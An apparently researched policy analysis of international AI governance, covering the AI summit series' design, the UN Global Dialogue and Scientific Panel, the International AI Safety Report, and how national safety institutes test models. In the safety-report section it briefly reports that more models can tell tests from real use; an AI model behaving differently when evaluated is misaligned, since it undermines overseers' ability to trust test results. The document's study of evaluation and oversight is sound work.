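Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028. The Swiss president announced both in New Delhi, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). Swiss officials have since said a key priority for Geneva is establishing "stable and effective processes" for global discussions on AI governance, according to Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026). Switzerland is the first host to make the form of the process a priority.

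### Five choices about the design

The most detailed plan for such a process is the memo by Velasco and colleagues, published in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Its 30 authors include academics from Britain, China and North America, staff of Google DeepMind, and Henry de Zoete, who led the British government's work on Bletchley. Representatives of earlier hosts also joined a workshop on it. These people knew a lot about how the first two summits worked, but some of them were judging their own work when they called those summits successful. Not every author agreed with every recommendation.

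They want the series to keep its focus on advanced AI (frontier models and specialised systems of similar capability), because no other forum specialises in it. The rest of the plan covers five choices. The most important is probably who takes part, since the participants would make several of the other decisions.

At present the host decides whom to invite. This is quick and lets the host fit the guests to the agenda, but attendance changes from year to year and the host may seem biased. A fixed membership based on agreed criteria would give continuity, although the criteria would be hard to agree and a few powerful states might dominate. The summit could also combine a permanent core with guests chosen by the host. Opening it to every country would give it the most legitimacy, but would make decisions harder to reach and probably weaker.

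Velasco and colleagues recommend splitting the summit into two tracks. Track 1 would be a core group negotiating on the risks and governance of advanced AI. States would qualify through their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, expert talent or regulatory frameworks. The leading companies would also take part, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would bring in a much wider group to discuss how advanced AI could serve the public interest. Governments would concentrate their political declarations on Track 1.

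The EU and 15 countries, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates, are listed as possible members of the proposed core. Thirteen Bletchley participants, including Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, are not on the list, and their exclusion is an obvious source of resentment. In the earlier example of five states, a small group could agree on a stricter rule because the reluctant states stayed out. But a core group with both the United States and China would still include the two governments whose disagreement matters most, so leaving out other participants may save time without making the result much stronger.

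Summit hosts can be chosen by fixed rotation, as in the G7; by competitive bids, as for the annual UN climate conferences; or by rotation among regions. Countries can also host jointly, as in Seoul. A fixed rotation is predictable, but a country's turn may come when it is not ready. Bidding selects hosts with money and enthusiasm, so it favours rich countries. Regional rotation spreads the work more fairly among regions that differ widely in their resources. Joint hosts share the costs but may reach deadlock. The recommendation is to rotate among regions, let the Track 1 countries in each region bid, and have Track 1 choose the winner two years in advance, which would give the winner time to prepare and work alongside the hosts before it.

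If only Track 1 members can host, Africa and Latin America would have no eligible bidder when their turn came, because none of the 16 suggested members is in either region. Velasco and colleagues also want neutral venues so that the major AI powers will attend, but Switzerland, a neutral country, isn't on the list and couldn't have hosted the 2027 summit under their rule. A simple fix would be to let Track 1 choose a host from outside its membership.

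A host that sets the agenda alone has a strong reason to make the summit succeed, but the next host may drop the subject. The alternatives are parallel workstreams run by different groups, a shared programme agreed by three successive hosts (as the EU's rotating presidencies do for 18 months at a time), and an international steering committee. The memo combines the last two. A "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts would coordinate the handover, while a committee of Track 1 members would keep a multi-year plan and set the Track 1 agenda. The host would set the Track 2 agenda and keep final authority over what its summit produced. Giving hosts that authority may be necessary to attract them, but it leaves a large gap, because the committee could put safety on the agenda without being able to make the host produce anything on it.

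A secretariat is the permanent office that handles an organisation's daily work. In the lightest version, which the G7 and G20 use, the host does nearly everything, perhaps with a small working group. This is cheap and flexible, but record-keeping suffers. At the other extreme, a formal secretariat with its own staff and budget would keep the best records and could follow up on commitments. But creating one would take long negotiations, and states might not trust it if a rival bloc housed it. An OECD secretariat, for example, would be awkward for China, which is not an OECD member.

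Velasco and colleagues choose the middle option, a small team that stays on from one summit to the next while each host adds its own people. The team could grow with the workload, and it could start tracking promises straight away. GovAI's *The AI Summit Series* warns that declarations and commitments on different topics could accumulate until nobody can follow them. The New Delhi Declaration alone added about nine voluntary initiatives, and it doesn't assign anyone to report on them in Geneva.

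Formalising the summits now would reverse the usual order. Governments normally sign a treaty that creates a secretariat, which then convenes the meetings, as with the UN climate convention. Starting with the meetings was easier, but negotiating a permanent structure may be harder now that many more countries attend and the summits cover more subjects.

The fifth choice is how often to meet. The options are an annual summit with working groups and online meetings in between, a flexible summit about every six months, or an annual summit with one interim meeting. Frequent summits help governments keep up with the technology, but they strain smaller countries and leave little time to carry out the last set of promises. The recommendation is the third option, with an interim meeting where ministers and technical experts from the core group would review progress and the latest science. In practice,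 the gap between summits has grown every time, from about six months between Bletchley and Seoul to nine before Paris, twelve before New Delhi and sixteen before Geneva.

### What has changed since

In their July 2026 update, also titled *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues found that governments had announced hosts through 2028, but that the series still relied on informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* also criticises the lack of a governing framework, central secretariat or coordinating body.

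| Element | Recommendation in January 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosting | Regional rotation with bids, decided two years ahead | Hosts known through 2028; informal selection |
| Secretariat | Small lasting team plus the host's staff | Ad hoc |
| Participants | Core group on advanced AI, wider group on public benefits | No fixed membership |
| Agenda | Troika of hosts and a core-group committee | Host-driven |
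| Frequency | Annual, with interim technical meetings | Sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva |

The original timetable allowed six months to name the next three hosts and begin setting up a secretariat. Governments took about 13 months to name the hosts and have not begun setting up the secretariat. This is not very surprising, since a government gains prestige by offering to host but would lose some control under a steering committee or a membership rule.

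Hosts do cooperate informally. India co-chaired the Paris summit before holding its own, and Switzerland plans to work with the United Arab Emirates as a partner for Geneva, as the Swiss president said in Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028*. Both arrangements pair the current host with the next one, whereas a troika would also include the previous host. This cooperation helps with logistics, but a host may pass on its own priorities rather than those of the series.

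Velasco and colleagues argue in the update that weak institutions limit the summits' long-term influence on policy. This is plausible but hard to demonstrate, because no more formal version of the series has ever existed for comparison. The closest available test is to ask what each proposed reform would have done at the summit where the agenda changed most.

### Would a secretariat have saved the Paris agenda?

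The secretariat in the plan probably would not have changed the subject of the Paris summit. It would keep records, arrange meetings and follow up on commitments, but it would have no say over a summit's subject. In Paris, its staff could have given every minister a list of which companies had published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. They could also have circulated the safety report widely and reminded the French organisers what earlier summits had agreed, but the organisers could still have ignored them.

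A troika would not have helped much either. For the Paris summit, it would have consisted of South Korea, France and India. France wanted a broad agenda, and India later held an even broader summit, so two of the three would probably have approved the change.

The G20's troika gives another reason for doubt, because it shows that coordination among past, present and future hosts works only as long as the current host wants it to. South Africa held the presidency in 2025 and handed it to the United States that December, which should have given South Africa a place in preparing the 2026 summit. But President Trump had already announced that South Africa would not be invited to that summit.

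A Track 1 committee with a plan covering several years would have had the best chance of keeping advanced AI on the French summit's programme. It could have reserved a day for the subject before France settled on its wider programme during 2024, when the American and British governments both still supported the Bletchley agenda. But Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the summit and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on his first day. The committee couldn't have made the new American government sign a statement about advanced AI.

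Better rules could have limited how far the host broadened the agenda in Paris, but they could not have stopped the most important participant from changing its policy. The lack of a secretariat therefore explains at most part of the outcome.

*What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, published by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues a month before the Paris summit, listed ensuring the future of the series among the summit's main aims. By that measure Paris succeeded, because India took over as host. A narrower agenda might have made it harder to attract the next host. The series survived partly because governments with little interest in its original subject could use it for other purposes, much as the Antarctic Treaty outlasted its members' plans for mining.

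The Antarctic case suggests that a group can last for decades without a permanent secretariat, and the G7 has never had one. But both have a known set of members who expect to keep meeting and to decide the agenda together. The AI summits have no such group. If governments were to adopt only one of the five recommendations, a settled core membership would probably do more for continuity than an office.

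### The UN's more formal alternative

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance has much of what the summits lack. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a resolution adopted in August 2025, the Dialogue is to meet every year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. For each session, the Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics, but the resolution lists subjects for discussion that include safe AI systems, human rights and human oversight, so a chair who wanted to drop safety would at least have to explain why.

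The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every UN member was entitled to come, so the host could not control the guest list. The UN's own page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, gives a figure of 163 delegations, though some accounts say all 193 members took part. The participants numbered about 3,000 and included more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

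The resolution requires the UN Scientific Panel to present its annual report at the Dialogue. This rule addresses a problem that arose in Paris. In Geneva, the panel's co-chairs presented the report to the full meeting, and no host could have moved the presentation to a side room without breaking the resolution. Governments that want future AI summits to discuss the International AI Safety Report could agree on a similar rule without a treaty or a secretariat.

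The Dialogue's future is less secure than this suggests. The resolution provides for annual meetings but names places only for 2026 and 2027. The Assembly will decide whether to continue the Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion in which some policy experts pointed out that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. That session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The informal summit series, by contrast, already has two future hosts lined up.

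The Dialogue was also slow to begin. Governments agreed in September 2024 to start it, spent 11 months on its terms and held the first session almost 11 months after that. By contrast, six months after the Bletchley summit, governments had already held a second summit and obtained promises from companies. To get consensus in the General Assembly, governments left military AI out of the Dialogue and provided no new money, so the Secretary-General has to support it from existing resources and voluntary contributions.

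The main product of the first session was a summary by its co-chairs. Before the meeting, the organisers consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Several experts in their discussion thought the session had gone fairly well, and more than one saw it as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance. Others found it abstract. The American delegation took part at working level, and a White House adviser gave its speech.

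The second session may go further, since its co-chairs must hold negotiations among governments on "common understandings" about priorities. These negotiations are closer to making policy than anything in the first session, but any agreement would only be an input to the review of the Compact.

### Keeping the United States and China in the room

The most serious objection to formalising the summits is that their informality kept the two leading AI powers involved. Velasco and colleagues partly accept this. They think the flexible format encouraged governments to join at first, and that too many rules might put some off. They also point out that the personal efforts of the British and French leaders may explain some of the high-level attendance.

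Recent American policy gives the objection some support. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would leave 66 international bodies, including the UN climate convention, one of the memo's examples of a process with a formal secretariat. The next month it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, although it had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier. The summit series has no membership, so the administration had not needed to resign and could easily return.

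Informality can help explain why the United States and China kept attending the summits, but not what they were willing to sign. The Paris and New Delhi summits were equally informal, yet the United States refused to sign the Paris text and signed the one in New Delhi. Of the four summits, only Bletchley and New Delhi produced a main government text that both countries endorsed. The Bletchley text let each country classify risks in its own way, and the New Delhi text required nothing specific. In Seoul, China stayed out of the ministers' statement. If getting both countries to sign requires texts as weak as New Delhi's, the summits will give later rule-makers very little to build on.

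The two countries do join some formal institutions. Both belong to the International Civil Aviation Organization, which has a treaty, a permanent secretariat and technical standards. They belong because their airlines can fly abroad only if other countries accept their aircraft and crews. Neither country has a similar practical need for an AI summit yet, and making the summits formal before they have one is likely to drive them away.

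States could disagree more about where to house a secretariat than about whether to create one. China is outside the OECD and, so far, outside the Network of safety institutes. The UN includes both China and the United States, but the American government reportedly didn't want the Paris statement even to mention the UN. The Geneva summit will already be linked to the UN, since it will take place back-to-back with a large AI conference run by the UN's telecommunications agency, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). This timing should make it easier for poorer countries to attend, but it may also make the American government more suspicious.

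The past, present and next hosts could lend staff to a small team, so that states would not have to choose an organisation to run the process. For the Geneva summit, the hosts would be India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, which all have working relations with both powers. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Switzerland expects to spend nearly 6 million francs on organising the whole summit, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). A few officials and a public register of past commitments would cost much less.

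The Swiss could also reserve a session for the safety report and announce a host for 2029, as the two-year rule would require. These steps would bind nobody and need no agreement on membership, which makes them realistic for June 2027 but also easy to undo. The first test of whether they last would come in 2028, when the United Arab Emirates could keep or drop them.

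## How can a few governments coordinate scientific assessments of AI?

The summits' agenda has moved from safety towards jobs and investment, but the scientific report that Britain commissioned at Bletchley has kept the same chair and largely the same subject. A small group of governments started that report. Since July 2026 it has had a UN counterpart, which the whole General Assembly set up. Both are scientific assessments, meaning periodic reviews of the evidence that appointed experts write to inform governments.

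An accepted scientific assessment can help resolve disagreements about evidence and make it harder for governments to present other objections as scientific doubt. In a hypothetical negotiation, two governments oppose a rule that would make developers test whether their models can help people build biological weapons. The first doubts that any model gives such help. The second accepts that some might, but thinks the tests would cost its companies too much. Good evidence might change the first government's mind, but the second will want a cheaper test or something in return. Without an accepted account of the evidence, the second government can also claim to share the first one's doubts, which sounds better than objecting to the cost.

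A scientific assessment can identify the questions nobody can answer yet, so governments know which parts of a rule they may need to revise. It can't settle whether they should adopt the rule, because two governments may accept the same estimate of a risk but disagree about how much risk to tolerate.

### What the climate panel offers

The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded in 1988. It published its first assessment in 1990, two years before governments signed the UN climate convention. Volunteer scientists review published studies for the IPCC, which does no research of its own, and governments and outside experts comment on their drafts.

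The authors control the long chapters, but governments must approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. Delegates spend several days on this with the authors in the room, and the authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. Once a government has approved a sentence, its negotiators can't easily dispute it at the next climate conference.

Governments also use this power to remove material they dislike. In one 2014 summary, delegates cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the charts stayed in the full report. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised, and puts the IPCC's assessment cycle at six to seven years. Oweke, who wrote the paper, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign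 Relations, an American think tank.

A six-year cycle is far too slow for AI. According to one study that the UN Scientific Panel cites, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, it would double ten times in six years, roughly a thousandfold increase. The trend may not last that long, but a report would still be badly out of date well before its replacement appeared.

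Other IPCC practices would also suit AI assessments. Its reports use fixed terms for uncertainty, so "likely" always means a probability of at least 66%. It also publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies. Its conflict-of-interest rules are worth copying too, though it adopted them only in 2011, 23 years after it was founded. By then it had admitted that its 2007 report was wrong to claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and an outside review had recommended reforms. An AI body needs such rules from the start because AI companies employ or fund many of the leading researchers.

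Line-by-line approval is the hardest feature to judge. If governments had to approve an AI report this way, the United States and China could each block any sentence about their own developers. But if no government approves anything, none has committed itself to accepting the facts. As a compromise, governments could approve a page or two of main findings and leave the rest to the authors. Neither of the AI assessments currently uses this approach.

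### The International AI Safety Report

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report from Yoshua Bengio on behalf of the governments that attended the 2023 Bletchley summit. Britain's AI Safety Institute said the IPCC inspired the report, but governments had much less control over it than they have over IPCC reports.

Britain also provides most of the secretariat's staff. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list nine people from the British institute and five from Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal that Bengio founded. According to the UK government (2025), Britain agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they found a suitable long-term international home for it. They had not moved it by February 2026.

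More than 30 people write the report under Bengio's leadership. Governments nominate the members of an advisory panel but not the writers. Canada's nominee on the UK government's July 2025 list of advisers, for example, is its chief science adviser. Outside specialists read early drafts. Senior researchers, the advisory panel, and reviewers from companies and civil society then read a combined draft. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their involvement gives the writers access to useful knowledge but also lets companies comment on an assessment of their own products.

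The writers decide which comments to accept. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, the chair is ultimately responsible for the report and makes the final decisions. The report may not recommend policies. If experts still disagree after trying to reach consensus, the writers can record the dissent.

This arrangement produces reports quickly. An interim version came out in May 2024, about six months after Bletchley, and the first full edition in January 2025. Even this pace was sometimes too slow. The writers finished the full edition in early December 2024, and Bengio had to add a note about striking test results that OpenAI announced later that month for its o3 model. He and his colleagues published a shorter update on capabilities in October 2025 and another on safeguards and risk management in November. Bengio explained that AI was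 moving too quickly for one publication a year.

In the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues found that AI capabilities were still improving, but unevenly. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still failed at some simple tasks, such as counting objects in a picture. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Several companies had released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Tests had also become less reliable because more models could distinguish them from real use. Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, but most risk management remained voluntary.

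For negotiators, the report's finding about biological weapons establishes, for example, that several developers took the risk seriously enough to act. Governments can still dispute how large the risk is, because the report doesn't establish that.

The report has also lost an important supporter, the United States. TechRound noted that the American nominee to the first advisory panel was Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce. The 2026 edition lists nominees from 29 countries, including China but not the United States. American companies and academics still took part, so the change probably had little effect on the quality of the evidence. But an American negotiator can now say that the US government had no part in the report.

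### The UN Scientific Panel

The UN panel took longer to set up because it depended on the same negotiations as the Global Dialogue. The General Assembly approved both by consensus in August 2025. An open call that autumn drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The Secretary-General chose 40 people and submitted their names to the Assembly.

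The consensus had broken down by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate" (Euronews, 2026). The panel nevertheless has two American members, the maximum for any nationality. China and Germany also have two each, and the other 34 members come from 34 different countries, including Iran, Israel, Russia, Cabo Verde, and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

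Members of the UN panel serve for three years in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from any government. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Once its members were appointed, the panel worked at least as fast as Bengio's original team. Most of the delay came from the negotiations and appointments beforehand.

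The report covers seven domains, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page lists:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic effects
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

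The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them, and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. The United States has an estimated 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

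The section on gaps may be just as useful to negotiators. The panel could not say with confidence whether time saved on individual tasks will add up to economic growth, how AI will change employment, or how much it raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument but found little evidence about which ones work. Governments that cite the panel in support of a particular law will therefore need other evidence that the law would work.

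The Assembly's mandate requires the panel to be policy-relevant without prescribing policy, so the report contains no formal recommendations. It comes close to advice, however, when it describes a UN platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists as "one promising option". Such a platform would also give more work to the UN, which hosts the panel. A critical article, Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, treats a UN-run Global AI Fund as the panel's proposal. At the launch, the Secretary-General told governments not to wait before agreeing on common rules, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That was his own advice, but many listeners will have heard it as the scientists' conclusion.

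A few governments have influenced this universal body too, by funding it. The panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder, and the panel acknowledges that it could not have done its work without them.

### How independent is the panel?

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, a detailed criticism published a week after the report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out, among other things, that the panel names its donors without giving amounts or conditions, and publishes no declarations of its members' interests. They object that readers therefore can't check whether anyone has captured the panel, and say plainly that these omissions are not evidence that anyone has.

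The UN responds on its FAQ page that members must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict, and that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. These protections are real, but disclosure works only if outsiders can see the disclosures or trust whoever reads them. This matters in practice because four of the 40 members, by Oweke's count, have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Excluding such people would deprive the panel of knowledge that few others have, while barring them from drafting passages about their employers would sacrifice much less of it.

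Tucker and colleagues also object to how the panel handles disagreement. Its mandate is to document where scientists agree and where they disagree, yet its report presents a "broad consensus" and warns only that no member is expected to endorse every point. Ressa told reporters that the panel had deliberately required broad scientific agreement before including a finding. This requirement protects the panel from charges of alarmism, but readers can't tell a claim that all 40 members support from one that a third of them doubt. The report warns that developers often assess the safety of their own systems, but the critics say it relies heavily on evidence from those developers and organisations close to them.

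The critics' remedies include publishing the method for reaching conclusions, showing minority views, creating a conflict-of-interest committee that can exclude members from some decisions, and pooling donations so that no government pays for a particular output. They also want to separate the scientific work from the secretariat. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims, coordinates the secretariat. According to Oweke, member states had not wanted it to have this role. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that first recommended the panel, so at least one critic wants it to succeed.

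The UN responded to a related accusation in September. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), published in the British newspaper Byline Times, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. That word could cover anything from a minor undeclared link to a serious one. Either way, acknowledging conflicts answers only part of the criticism, because Tucker and colleagues consider disclosure insufficient without rules on what happens next.

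Most of these problems would be fairly easy to fix before the next annual report. The founding resolution lets the panel write its own procedures, so it can publish its methods and its members' interests without asking the General Assembly. The funding and the secretariat would be harder to change because that depends on governments and UN officials.

### Did the early report shape the later panel?

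Tucker and colleagues find the panel's heavy emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk unexplained, and note that it matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. Early leadership has worked if the safety report, which began with 28 countries and the EU, has influenced the priorities of a body that serves 193 countries.

The UN panel and the safety report share several people. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. Three other UN panel members worked on the safety report: Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany were senior advisers on the 2026 edition, and Balaraman Ravindran was on its advisory panel. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was on the safety report's first advisory panel. Mila, which helps staff the safety report, says that several members of its community contributed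 to the UN report.

The panel also draws on the earlier work, which makes the 2026 safety report a precedent. The panel's 386 references include that report and the first interim update, and its executive summary adopts the safety report's idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must act before the evidence is clear or risk acting too late.

But the UN would probably have thought of the panel itself without the Bletchley summit. The Secretary-General launched the High-Level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, days before the summit. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* recounts that this body recommended an international scientific panel. The proposal then went through the Compact and the General Assembly. Canada and France had already proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC, in 2018.

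Even the overlap in people is weaker evidence of the safety report's influence on the UN panel than it seems. Bengio was already on the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board when he took on the report, and he is one of the most famous AI researchers in the world, so the panel might well have elected him anyway. The panel also didn't copy the report's structure. The safety report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, while the panel's seven domains also cover benefits, human rights and culture.

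So the early report seems to have moderately influenced what the panel wrote but to have had little effect on the panel's creation. The panel has also influenced the report. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the UN panel's broader work, and dropped subjects such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact.

### Merge, divide or feed

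| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate | Request from governments at Bletchley; British commission | General Assembly resolution |
| Membership | Chair, over 30 writers, and advisers from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | 40 experts with three-year terms |
| Speed | Interim version in six months; editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two updates between them | First report ten months after the resolution and four after the first meeting; then annual, with shorter briefs on single subjects |
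| Scope | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI, excluding military uses |
| Government role | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint members, with no approval of the text |

Governments could merge the British-led safety report with the UN panel. The report needs a permanent home, and the UK government said in a January 2025 press release that talks on the UN Compact and among the safety institutes would inform the choice. A merger would save experts from reviewing much the same studies twice, and it would give the work on frontier risks a universal mandate. It would also fix the narrow scope, small number of stakeholders and short mandate that IAPS's *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* attributed to the report before the UN panel existed.

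Under the UN panel, the safety report would lose the independence of a small team with one person in charge. A finding that now needs Bengio's approval would need broad agreement among 40 people from many disciplines, and disputed evidence about new dangers would be the most likely to be left out. The report would also come under the Assembly's ban on military subjects. The risk has a precedent in climate science. In the mid-1980s, the UN's weather and environment agencies and an international scientific council set up a small advisory group on greenhouse gases. Governments, especially the American one, wanted a body they could control more. This led to the IPCC, which soon made the small group redundant.

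The work is already partly divided by subject, but both reports still cover cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, labour markets and human autonomy. Some overlap is useful because two teams can catch each other's mistakes. A strict division would also give governments that dislike the subject of frontier risk an excuse to ignore it, since they could say the universal panel had left it to a smaller group.

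The third option is for the UN panel to build on the faster safety report. This needs no new mandate, since the panel's job is to review existing research and it already cites the safety report. Bengio's team would examine new frontier evidence quickly and in detail. The UN panel would then decide which findings held up, add evidence on the problems of poorer countries, and present the result to every government at the Global Dialogue. European countries did something similar with air pollution. Eleven of them began a joint study through the OECD in 1972, which confirmed that sulphur travelled long distances across borders. A wider monitoring programme that included the Soviet bloc followed, and in 1979 governments signed a convention on cross-border air pollution.

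Feeding looks like the best of the three, because it keeps the speed and the wide membership. Its main weakness is that the two reports could seem to confirm each other when they are repeating the same judgement. If the UN panel takes a claim from the safety report, and the same man leads both teams, their agreement adds very little evidence for it. The UN panel could reduce the problem by asking members who had no role in the safety report to review whatever it borrows, and by tracing important claims back to the original studies.

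The panel could also publish more often. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that each of the panel's working groups produce a report and an update six months later, as well as special reports on urgent topics. The panel plans short briefs on subjects such as child safety, though Oweke notes that they get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

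The UN panel plans a fuller report in 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, and it will present its findings at the Dialogue in early May. Bengio's team released both full editions of its report shortly before a summit, and the next summit is in late June. If it does so again, its new evidence will arrive too late for the UN panel to use. An interim update by about February would solve this, and Britain could arrange it with Bengio without asking any other government.

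## How do national safety institutes build common testing practice?

Both scientific assessments review evidence that others produced, and developers supply much of the evidence on frontier models. Safety institutes are the main public alternative because they run their own tests. If several of them test the same way, one country can use another's results, and governments that later write rules on testing have a method to copy.

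Britain and the United States both announced institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. The American institute formally opened in February 2024, and that April the two governments agreed to develop tests together (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). At the Seoul summit on 21 May, ten countries and the EU issued a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. On 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

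Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten as of July 2026. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but take part only through the EU, while Kenya joined without signing it. China and India are still not members. India announced its own safety institute in January 2025, and in July 2026 a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation tools under a separate initiative, as Tanner and colleagues note.

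Most members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes are technical offices with no power to demand a model from its developer, delay its release or impose a fine. The EU's AI Office is the exception because it belongs to the European Commission, which under the AI Act can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. The Network itself has no such powers, and its founding mission statement qualifies each of its four priorities (research, testing, guidance and inclusion) with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

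### Why two institutes can disagree about one model

Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of its attempts at each task, and three institutes let it try every task five times. The first institute reports the share of attempts that succeed, 30%. The second counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds, and reports about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). The third requires at least three successes, and reports about 16%. All three figures are correct, but the second is more useful for judging whether a persistent criminal could get what he wants from the model, and the third is more useful for deciding whether a hospital could rely on it.

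The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance that the members completed in July, covers most of the other reasons that results disagree. A prompt that suits one model may work poorly on another. Inference settings, which control how a model generates its answers, also affect results. A model usually does better when the evaluator lets it reason for longer, particularly in advanced mathematics. The company that runs the model may have compressed it to save money, so two institutes can test what is nominally the same model and measure different abilities. One institute may also have switched off the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests.

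Tools add further differences when the model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated search tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The tool did not accept a common way of writing searches, but agents often used the real site's conventions anyway, so a capable agent could look incompetent.

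Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into drawing out a model's abilities. An institute that spends a month improving its prompts will often find abilities that another misses in an afternoon. A low score may therefore mean either that the model lacks an ability or that the evaluators didn't try hard enough to draw it out.

### Three joint tests

The members have published three joint exercises, all mainly about how to test. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for a later exercise and found none.

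| Exercise | Led by | Models tested | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge, in several languages |
| February 2025 (full report in June) | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Harmful requests in ten languages; cybersecurity |
| July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | In the leakage and fraud tests, two unnamed models acting as agents | Leaks of sensitive information and fraud, in nine languages; cybersecurity |

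The first was a proof of concept using a model that anyone could download. The Korea AI Safety Institute concluded from it that testing in several languages was feasible and that institutes needed to align their methods.

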